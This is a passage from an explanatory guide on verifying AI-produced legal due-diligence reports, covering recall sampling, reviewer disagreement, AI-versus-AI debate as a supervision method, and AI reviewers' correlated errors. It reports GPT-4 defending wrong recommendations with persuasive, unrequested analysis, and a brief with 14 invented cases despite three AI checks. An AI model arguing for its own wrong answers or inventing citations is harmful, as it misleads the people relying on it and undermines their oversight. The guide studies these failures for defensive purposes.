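Courts still use this design. In 2025 a New Jersey judge ordered it in a lawsuit over insulin prices, after Express Scripts had proposed a validation sample that excluded documents that had gone through quality control. The judge accepted the company's commitment to aim for recall of at least 70%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025).

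The buyer's lawyers can use the same sampling method, but they should not accept the same recall target. If they found 60 contracts at a recall of 70% to 80%, they would have missed 15 to 26 others. That may be tolerable in a lawsuit with millions of overlapping emails, where another document often contains the same information. But if the lawyers miss the contract that lets the biggest customer leave, they can't learn about that right from another contract.

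They also have to sample from everything that the AI or a reviewer discarded. If the AI flagged 75 contracts and a junior associate struck out 15 as false alarms, those 15 belong in the pile with the other 1,125. Otherwise the sample can't include any contracts the associate struck out by mistake.

### When reviewers disagree about the right answer

All these calculations treat the person who rereads the documents as correct. A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave gives reasons to doubt that. It compared two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In one, Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR, decided which documents were responsive. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes the other, in which a 24-person team worked with an older machine-learning tool. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the earlier decisions and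 found 73 responsive ones. Measured against the expert's labels, recall was 88% for aiR and 64% for the team, although the older tool's elusion test had given a recall of 100%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and concluded that the two headline figures are not comparable. In the team's process, a document counted as found only if both the tool and a human reviewer selected it, while aiR's choices counted without human approval. When human approval was required for both, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for aiR. Without human approval, recall was 97.2% for the older tool and 88% for aiR, though the older tool reached 97.2% by selecting about three-quarters of the collection.

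Cormack and Grossman developed methods that compete with both tools, and their reanalysis favours those methods, but their figures on disagreement do not depend on which method is better. The team rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the team accepted. Researchers often measure agreement as overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. Here it was 0.32, compared with 0.16 to 0.35 between professional reviewers in earlier studies. Even when one expert labelled the same documents twice, the overlap was only 0.60 to 0.81.

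Lawyers should agree more often on whether a contract has a change-of-control clause than on whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit, because the first question is narrower. They will still disagree sometimes. For example, it may be unclear whether a clause that forbids assignment "by operation of law" covers a particular sale, so two good lawyers could label it differently.

When missed contracts are rare, small errors by the person rereading the sample can greatly distort the estimate. If that person wrongly sees a clause in one of every hundred clean contracts, a sample of 300 will produce about three finds even if the AI missed nothing, and the estimate of 11 missed contracts would be entirely false. If the person instead overlooks a third of the clauses, three finds imply about 17 missed contracts, and recall is 78% rather than 84%.

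Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which the reviewer sees the AI's label wherever it differs from their own, may change their decision, and logs every change. This would catch many false finds, but it also makes it easier for the reviewer to give in to the AI. The lawyers would do better to have someone else settle each conflict from the contract alone, without knowing which answer came from the AI. If two of the three finds are clear and one remains arguable, they can report a recall of 89% or 84%, depending on how one reads that clause. The true figure may be lower, because nobody will recheck a contract in which both the AI and the reader missed the clause.

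### What courts require of generative AI review

Between 30 June and 7 July 2026, the federal court for the Northern District of California issued three orders that took different approaches. In the first, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn had used aiR to make the final decisions on responsiveness, and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, but the court refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over. Two days later, in a case against Uber that involved older technology, the court ordered the company to produce a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked non-responsive. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, expect courts to keep reaching different conclusions where the parties have no agreement on disclosure.

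The third order, in *James v. Cerebras*, adopted rules the parties had negotiated. They must disclose their prompts and sample the documents the AI excluded, at 95% confidence with a margin of two percentage points. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that they expect elusion of no more than 3%. By the usual formula, that margin requires a thorough sample of about 2,400 documents, but the 3% limit would be far too loose for the deal. It would allow 34 missed contracts among the 1,140, for a recall of 64%.

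These disputes concern how much one side in a lawsuit must reveal to its opponent. A buyer can get its own lawyers' sampling results without a court order by making them part of the assignment.

### Documents missing from the data room

No sample of the 1,200 contracts can reveal a contract that the seller never uploaded. Gilbert's protocol has the same limit and explicitly assumes that the collection is complete.

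Losses at successive stages compound. In an example from ACEDS, search terms capture half of the responsive documents and software then finds 70% of those, so recall for the whole process is 35%. Sidley reports that the judge in a 2024 copyright case against OpenAI ordered the parties to disclose recall for the whole process. In due diligence, if the data room holds 95% of the company's contracts with a change-of-control clause and the AI finds 85% of those, the lawyers learn of only 81% of them.

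The AI may also have skipped files that are in the data room. The *Cerebras* rules require each side to list the types of document it excluded from AI analysis, such as images, spreadsheets and poor scans, and to explain how it reviewed them instead. The buyer's lawyers should ask for a similar list before they start sampling. If the AI was given 1,200 contracts and processed only 1,170, someone has to read the other 30.

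ACEDS lists signs of missing documents in lawsuits, and most of them carry over to a data room:

- A contract mentions a side letter, schedule or earlier amendment that isn't there.
- The folder holds a first and a third amendment but no second.
- One business unit has far fewer contracts than a similar one, or none from a particular year.
- The lawyers requested a category of document and received nothing.
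- Press releases, regulatory filings or other outside records mention an agreement that the seller has not provided.

AI is well suited to this search. It can extract every reference to another document from the 1,200 contracts, and ordinary software can compare the results with the data room's index. The lawyers should also check the index against the customer ledger and public records of the company's loans, because a missing agreement may not be mentioned in any document the seller uploaded.

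Many gaps will have an innocent explanation. The parties may have abandoned the second amendment before signing it, or a small customer may buy on standard terms without a separate contract. The lawyers should send the seller one list of the gaps and ask for each document or a written statement that it does not exist. If the seller can't account for a contract with a major customer, the lawyers can ask the customer for a copy, with the seller's permission, or tell the buyer that the question remains open.

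### Memos and summaries

Lawyers can check a memo for omissions by comparing it with a list of facts from its source documents. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that does this for summaries of depositions, the transcripts of witnesses' sworn testimony before trial. An AI model first extracts self-contained facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. A model then compares the summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. The lawyer can click through to the testimony behind the missing facts and decide what to add.

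The prototype can also compare two summaries of the same deposition. It highlights the facts they share and those that only one contains, and separately lists the facts that both leave out. This list is especially useful because two AI summaries that agree may be missing the same facts.

Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines, but they report no test with lawyers, so it is unknown how many omissions it helps people catch. An AI model also produces the list of facts, and it may miss the same passage that was left out of the summary. Even a good summary leaves out most of what a witness said. If the system lists 400 facts and marks 340 as missing, a lawyer who has to check all 340 may save little time compared with reading the transcript.

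They hope to let users add facts to the list and mark some as vital. The buyer's lawyers could already do this for a memo on the company's key relationships. Before reading the memo, they would go through the main contracts and write down perhaps 25 points that it must cover. If the memo covers 22 of them, the lawyers can report that count and name the other three. The count is meaningful because they fixed the list in advance, but it can't show what the list left out.

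## Testing whether the conclusion holds

Suppose the buyer's lawyers have corrected every wrong statement in the AI's report and read the contracts it missed, none of which turned out to be important. The report still wrongly concludes that the sale puts no major contract at risk.

The company being sold has annual revenue of $100 million. The AI treated a contract as major if it brings in at least 5% of that revenue. Customers could end some contracts because of the sale, but the largest of these brings in only $4 million a year. However, five of them, worth $2.8 million a year each, are with the same hospital group, which signed a separate contract for each of its regions. If the group dislikes the buyer, it can end all five at once, and the company would lose 14% of its revenue.

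The AI reached the wrong conclusion because it counted revenue by contract instead of by customer. A reviewer won't find this error by comparing the report's statements about the five contracts with their sources, because the statements are all correct. Searching for omissions won't reveal it either, because the AI flagged all five contracts.

A set of statements can also be misleading even when each one is true. If 20 small customers each have a 5% chance of leaving, "this customer will probably stay" is true of every one. But if they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

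### The answer in the interview notes

Management consultants faced a similar problem in one of the first large experiments on generative AI at work, which used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 373 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group a business case and asked which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet in the case looked complete, but the accompanying interview notes contained details that changed what the figures meant.

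| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a short course on prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Graders who did not know the right answer rated AI users' recommendations as more coherent, even among consultants who had picked the wrong brand. A partner who judged the work by how well it read would have been misled.

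*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and that the consultants followed GPT-4. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomised access to the AI, not how much people trusted it. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The abstract's "19% less likely" is a fall of 19 percentage points, to about 65% for the two AI groups combined.

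The researchers deliberately chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, so these figures don't measure how often AI misleads consultants. Newer models might well find the clue. The experiment is still useful as history, because checking the recommendation's figures against the spreadsheet would not have exposed the mistake.

### Writing an answer first

When the senior lawyer lists the expected contracts before opening the report, they could also write down their answer to the main question, how sure they are, and what would change their mind. In the deal, the lawyer might write, "This is probably safe, but the buyer should ask for a lower price if it could lose a tenth of revenue."

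The lawyer's 10% threshold refers to total revenue lost, while the AI's 5% refers to revenue per contract, so the AI's lower figure isn't necessarily stricter. Without the written note, the lawyer would probably have adopted the AI's definition unknowingly.

Some evidence suggests that reading order matters. *First Impressions* (2026) studied AI summaries of user reviews and found that the summaries influenced people most when they read them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion.

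People who are confident in their own answer are also less likely to switch to the AI's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, participants switched to the AI's in 81.8% of cases at the lowest confidence and 35.9% at the highest. The study had only 27 participants, and it doesn't show that the confident ones were right to keep their answers.

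People who override an AI are often wrong to do so. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two overrides in three replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When a lawyer's answer differs from the AI's, someone therefore has to go back to the contracts and find out why, rather than just replace the AI's answer with the lawyer's.

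### What happens when people try to verify an answer

Answering first was not enough in the two studies closest to the lawyers' situation. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. Participants in both studies guessed the answer before seeing anything from the AI.

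In Study 1, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5. The researchers selected the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants first read two arguments from the AI, one for each possible answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely and gave a final answer, spending about seven minutes on each question.

Participants started at 55% correct and finished at 71%, but they would have done better by copying the model. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

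The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants still got the right answer in 72 of those cases. The overall score was 71%, so they must also have rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, more than the 72 they gained by doubting it. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

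Study 2 gave people more time and let them look things up. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. After guessing, participants read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and its reasoning. They then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI. Half also received questions written by GPT-4 that they could research to test its answer.

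The list made no significant difference. People who had it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, and many of them simply asked people to check individual steps in the AI's reasoning.

After doing the research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants may have become surer of the conclusion each time they found support for any claim in the answer. The effect persisted in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

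Ten more people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But their average gives no sign that seeing the AI's answer made people less accurate overall. The clearer problem is that research made people more confident in wrong answers.

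An associate told to "verify this" is in much the same position, with about the same 20 minutes. If 95% of the report's statements are true, nearly every search will find support, and each one will make the conclusion seem safer without testing it. A better instruction would be, "Assume that the sale does endanger a major part of the business. What would we expect to find in the documents, and is it there?"

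Recchia and colleagues did not test that wording. Their participants were not experts in the subjects, and both models are now old. Lawyers know more about contracts and can read the originals, so they should do better. But a stronger AI could make the problem worse, because a reviewer who has found it right many times has more reason to expect it to be right again.

### Making the case for the opposite

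Arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, so the lawyers could have someone argue against the report. In the deal, a commercial lawyer would write one page arguing that the sale endangers revenue the buyer is paying for, using only clauses and figures from the data room. The lawyer adds up the contracts that customers could end and gets $31 million. A colleague replies that dozens of customers would all have to leave at once for the buyer to lose that much. The lawyer then has to find out how many separate customers hold those contracts.

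Psychologists disagree about how well such a devil's advocate works. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Charlan Nemeth describes an early experiment in which groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the real participants favoured a low amount. In some groups, a scripted fourth member used the same arguments for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter then considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in defence of their original view.

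*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the advocate failed because nobody knew what that person really thought. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to believe it. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates.

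*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, also found that groups whose members started with genuinely different preferences were less likely to look only for supporting information than groups that used a devil's advocate.

Other studies report more favourable results for devil's advocacy. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave each member of a team a different clue to the best decision. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that simply talked, but they also had more personal conflict. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise earlier research as showing that the technique improves on unchallenged expert advice.

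These results are mostly compatible because the studies used different comparisons. A devil's advocate does worse than a sincere dissenter but better than no organised disagreement. The results still conflict on whether an advocate can entrench the group's view, as Nemeth found. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that an advocate makes the search for information less one-sided, but not as much as real dissent does. Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, while the teams in Waddell and colleagues' study had to find a best answer, which is closer to due diligence. None of these experiments involved AI.

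The lawyers can get some of the benefit of real dissent by collecting everyone's written answers before they meet. If one of them already doubts that the sale is safe, that person should write the opposing page. If nobody has doubts, it is still worth assigning someone to argue the opposing side.

### Two AIs and a human judge

A firm could also have two AIs argue opposite sides and let a lawyer decide between them. AI safety researchers developed this method, which they call debate, to help people supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

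Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, one true and one false, over three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who had a single AI that argued for one statement and answered questions.

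The debate group's improvement is encouraging, but the group started below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages correspond to 92 people, so the 95% range for the final score is about 47% to 68%, which still includes 50%. Combining several people's separate answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. If several lawyers read the arguments, they should therefore record their verdicts before talking to each other.

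*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI. When the single AI argued against what they already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

This seems to contradict Recchia and colleagues, who found no overall gain from showing both sides, but the baselines were different. The single AI in Carro and colleagues' experiment had to defend the false statement half the time, so people who always believed it would score 50%. In Recchia's studies, the AI gave its own answer and was right 75% of the time, which is much harder to beat. The debate experiments show that two advocates are better than one who may have been told to mislead. They don't show whether debate is better than trusting a system that is usually right, which is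 what a law firm needs to know.

The evidence also conflicts on cases where the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people the AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This helped on the 46 questions the AI had got right but produced no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. This may be because both of the AI's top answers can be wrong, whereas in Recchia's Study 1 one of the two arguments always supported the truth. The lawyers should therefore ask for the case against the specific conclusion rather than the AI's second answer.

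Reviewers also have an advantage over the judges in these experiments because they can open the contracts. They can require both AIs to cite a clause or ledger entry for every point, then read those sources before deciding which AI is right.

### Finding the assumption that would reverse the answer

The lawyers can also list everything that must be true for the conclusion to follow from the statements. The person who argued the opposite case is a good choice for this. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with having someone present a full counter-proposal in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. In a planning task with 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

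For "no major contract is at risk", the list might include these:

| Assumption | What follows if it is false | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract is a separate decision | One customer could end several at once | Group the revenue by customer |
| Last year's revenue shows what a contract is worth | A small contract may be about to become a large one | Compare it with next year's signed orders |
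| Only contracts that bring in revenue can be major | The company could lose a supplier it can't replace | Ask the head of operations |
| The buyer will repay the bank loan at closing | The lender may be able to demand its money back | Ask the buyer |

The lawyers should start with assumptions that are quick to test and could reverse the answer, such as grouping revenue by customer. The report gives the 5% threshold but doesn't say whether the AI combined contracts with the same customer before applying it. The lawyers also want to know this because it could affect other parts of the report.

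### Changing a fact

Lawyers can test a conclusion by changing the AI's input and running the analysis again. Before each run, they write down whether the change should alter the conclusion, so that they can't explain away a surprise afterwards. They make the changes in a labelled copy of the files, so that an invented figure can't end up in the real report.

| Change | What should happen | What happens |
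|---|---|---|
| Raise one customer contract with a termination right from 4% of revenue to 20% | The AI should report a major contract at risk | It does |
| Delete the termination rights from the five hospital contracts | The AI should report much less revenue at risk | The conclusion stays the same, with no mention of the difference |
| Combine the five hospital contracts into one, with the same terms and total revenue | The conclusion should stay the same | The AI now reports a major contract at risk |

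The change in the last row is the decisive test because it leaves the buyer's risk the same. The hospital group can take away the same $14 million whether it has signed one document or five. The AI changed its answer because it had counted each contract separately. A reviewer who tried only the change in the first row would have concluded that the AI was responding sensibly.

AI answers can vary from run to run, so the lawyers should run the original files and each altered version several times. If the original files sometimes produce "at risk", a single reversal is weak evidence that the alteration changed the answer.

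The test shows how the AI counted, but the lawyers still need the ledger and the five contracts to establish the real risk. They should also look for other customers with several contracts, including any that signed through subsidiaries with different names.

### Asking again in other words

Asking the question differently can also expose the mistake, provided more than the wording changes. If the lawyers ask, "Are all the major contracts safe?", the AI will still consider each contract separately and probably repeat its answer. They could instead ask, "Which customers could leave because of the sale, and how much revenue does each bring in?" The AI would then have to total the revenue for each customer, and the hospital group should appear with $14 million.

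Reviewers should test an AI's conclusion in a new session that doesn't contain the first answer. Arguing with the AI in the original conversation can go badly. When consultants questioned GPT-4's business recommendations, it responded with persuasive arguments and large amounts of analysis they hadn't asked for, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". A study of one older model doesn't support so broad a claim, but it is a good reason not to treat an AI's defence of its own answer as a check.

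If an associate asks "Are you sure?", the AI may produce a longer justification of the 5% threshold. Asking for a table of revenue by customer is more useful, because the associate can check every line against the ledger.

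## Using other AI models as checkers

The lawyers' plan leaves the 120 bottom-tier statements without individual checks, but an AI model could check all 240 statements in minutes. In Litvak's (2026) test of AI reviewers, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, GPT-5.5 reviewed a research paper for about 30 cents. The lawyers' time costs more, because they have to find out which of the model's objections are right.

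| Arrangement | What a human reviewer gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the report rereads it | A cheap first pass | False alarms, and misreadings it is likely to repeat |
| A different model reviews the report | Some errors that the first model would miss | False alarms, including some from gaps in the second model's knowledge |
| Several models review it, and software pools their findings | The widest list of possible errors | The most false alarms and duplicates |
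| One step proposes errors and another tests each one | A shorter list with fewer false alarms | Real errors that the test wrongly dismisses |

### Rereading and second opinions

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the first two arrangements. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then inserted five errors into each. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed them.

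When Claude reviewed its work twice in the same session, it had the lowest F1 of the ten set-ups, 21.7%. In a fresh session that contained only the finished work, it scored 28.6%. GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, but its lead over Claude's fresh session could easily be due to chance.

Adding a GPT-5.4 review to a Claude review caught more errors than adding a second Claude review. One fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors. A second fresh Claude review raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85 (56.7%).

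This may only mean that GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare the two approaches, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that chance could explain. The 56.7% was the best result for a mixed pair, and other runs gave as little as 44.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. A firm that adds a second model should therefore choose a strong one.

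Only about 30% of the findings matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real faults that Claude made while writing, but Song's automatic scoring counted them as false alarms.

### Pooling findings

Litvak tested pooling on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. Some errors were altered sentences, and others were deleted material, such as an explanation of how the researchers calculated their main measure. The reviewers were versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and two commercial review tools.

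The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the general-purpose models caught 91, and the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times added nothing. An AI judge decided which of the systems' comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

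The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the disclosures about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and the statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reader would ask whether the researchers had tried many analyses and reported only the best one, but none of the systems raised that question.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the number of comments gives an idea of how much work it would take to review them. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors and made 512 comments. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments in total. Even if three-quarters were duplicates, reviewing the rest at five minutes each would take a person about 76 hours for ten papers.

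A firm could shorten the list by keeping only the errors that most of the models report, but that would lose much of the benefit of pooling, because only one or two models report many of the extra errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how many correct answers a majority vote can lose. For 98.4% of the questions in its benchmark, at least one model answered correctly. The majority answer of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

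### How many false alarms are too many

*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured how often an AI checker raised false alarms in 60 papers on AI research. People examined all 316 mistakes the checker reported and confirmed 263 of them (83%). They considered only 86 of those substantive, about one in four of all the reports. The checker also caught 60% of 90 planted errors.

The results were worse on financial documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 973 mostly Chinese documents containing 4,123 errors. GPT-4o had the best overall F1, at 48.3%, but its F1 was 38% on reasoning errors, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicts a table. The paper's figures imply that for every 100 reasoning errors, GPT-4o found 57 and raised about 144 false alarms, while human reviewers found 44 and raised about 8.

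GPT-4o generated the planted errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. However, a finding counted only if the model also named the right type of error, which inflated its count of false alarms. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones should do better. But F1 fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words, which is a reason to give an AI reviewer one contract and its amendments at a time rather than the whole data room.

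As with citations, a larger share of flags are false alarms when errors are rare. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built test tasks for AI agents from professional sources such as company filings, and put them through several rounds of checks. Two models then audited 50 finished tasks in each of four fields. In energy and medicine, they flagged 2 to 4 of the 50. The researchers rechecked the flagged tasks and confirmed two problems in energy and none in medicine.

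In finance, the models found every problem that the human experts had found. But the experts had confirmed substantive problems in only 12 of the 186 finance tasks they reviewed. At that rate, a set of 50 tasks would include about three with such problems, too few to show that the models rarely miss anything.

The buyer's lawyers should accept more false alarms in the higher tiers. Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to decide whether a flag is real. By the earlier estimates, catching an error in the bottom tier saves 50 minutes, so reading the flags is worth the time if at least one in ten is real. In the middle tier, catching an error saves 590 minutes, so one in 118 is enough. In the top tier, the threshold is about one in 1,200, so the lawyers should read every flag.

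### Proposing errors and testing them

If there are too many flags to read, a second AI step can test them first. Nie, Ye and colleagues developed this method for mathematics, where AI now produces more proofs than experts have time to read (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, 2026). Their system, OSVerify, splits a proof into halves and then quarters, and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part. A separate step then classifies each suspected error on its own, 16 times, as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. If enough of the 16 classifications of any one error are "serious", the system rejects the proof.

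OSVerify assumes that judging one specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues compared it with a simpler method, in which the same model judged the whole proof 16 times and voted. They set both methods to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, voting accepted 61.6% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify accepted 29.6%.

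On average across three sets of problems, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b left people 46% fewer invalid proofs to read, or 57% fewer after the researchers trained the testing step. With GPT-5 mini, the published figures work out to a reduction of about 35%. The researchers chose each method's cut-off on the same proofs they used to score it, so both methods would probably do somewhat worse on new proofs.

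The buyer's lawyers would have to change OSVerify's settings. In mathematical research, valid proofs are rare and losing one is a serious mistake, so OSVerify limits how many it rejects. In the deal, most statements are right, and the more serious mistake is to let a wrong one through. The testing step should therefore dismiss a flag only when the contract clearly contradicts it. The lawyers could use this step for the bottom tier and skip it for the top tier, where even a very doubtful flag is worth five minutes of checking.

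The wording of the instructions also matters. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on manuscripts with 145 known errors. Telling the models to verify the content raised the share of errors they detected from 12.1% to 22.2%. The instructions should leave out any expected error rate, because the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment checked far less when it believed errors were rare.

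### Which model should review

A model that answers questions well may still be a poor reviewer. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) compared two models that each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Each then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were right, and could replace them.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers afterwards |
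|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku corrected more errors than the other model, but it also made enough correct answers wrong that the work ended up worse overall. Test scores would have given a firm no reason to prefer either model as a reviewer. A firm would do better to try the candidates on old reports whose errors it already knows, and to count the errors they correct separately from the correct answers they make wrong.

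The rule that reviewers record errors without editing the report should apply to AI as well. If Haiku could only have flagged answers, the 122 correct answers that it made wrong would have stayed in place, and each would have been a false alarm. Dismissing them would still have taken someone about ten hours, at five minutes each.

### Errors that models share

Like human reviewers, AI models add less to each other's work when they miss the same errors. In Song's test, the Claude review found 37% of the 150 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 43%. Together they would have found about 96 if they had missed errors independently, but they found 85 because they tended to catch the same ones.

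Litvak's results show the same pattern more strongly. If the eleven systems' misses were independent, their catch rates imply that all of them would miss the same error less than once in 6,000 errors. In fact, all eleven missed the same seven in 100. Several were versions of the same model, but the commercial tools missed these errors too.

Studies differ on how far models' errors overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested three leading models on judging whether work met a list of requirements, and their mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. In the Colombian law benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These findings can all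 be true because models may often fail on different questions but make the same mistake when they fail on the same one.

Two answers that agree can therefore both be wrong. Bui and Mai also examined 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore that a small AI model had produced. They compared the figure quoted in each report with the latest result of the model's calculation. The two agreed in 43 reports, but both were wrong in 35 of those, so someone who rechecked only the disagreements would have missed all 35.

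The same could happen with the statement about the supplier's 90 days' notice. If the second model receives only the report and the 2019 agreement it cites, it will probably confirm the statement, because the 2022 amendment is in another file. In *VADE*, one AI agent repeats an analysis without seeing the first agent's conclusions, and another compares the two. Chen and colleagues warn that "Agreement is not proof", so the comparing agent also reopens the evidence to look for premises that both analyses share. The buyer's lawyers should likewise give the second model the whole contract folder and ask what happens if control changes, before showing it the report's answer.

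Suppose the second model finds no error in a top-tier statement, and the lawyers assume it catches 93% of errors, as the pooled systems did in Litvak's test. They would then estimate the chance of an error at about 0.4% instead of 5%, and the formula for checking time would give 7 minutes instead of 20.

Now suppose that half of the errors are misreadings the two models share, and that the second model catches 80% of the rest, or 40% of all errors. The chance of an error in a cleared statement is then still about 3%, and the best checking time is 18 minutes. If the lawyers spend 7 minutes, they miss about eight times as many errors, for a net loss of about 26 minutes per statement. If they spend the original 20 minutes, they lose less than one minute. Since they don't know how many errors the models share, they should not shorten the check of a top-tier statement when an AI review finds nothing.

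Repeating the AI review does not remove the problem. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake, even though the AI reviews used much newer models than those in Song's and Litvak's tests.

### Three rounds of AI review and 14 invented cases

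In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes a lawyer who relied on AI checks alone. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of several companies that a toy maker had sued over trademarks in New York. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. It cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist.

Feldman said he found cases through Google and then used AI to review the brief three times. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal research service with AI features, used Paxton AI to check the citations, and then ran the brief "through AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself, saying he hadn't had time to go to a law library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis.

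Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, spotted the invented cases within two days and asked Feldman to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a corrected version. MacMull refused and told the court.

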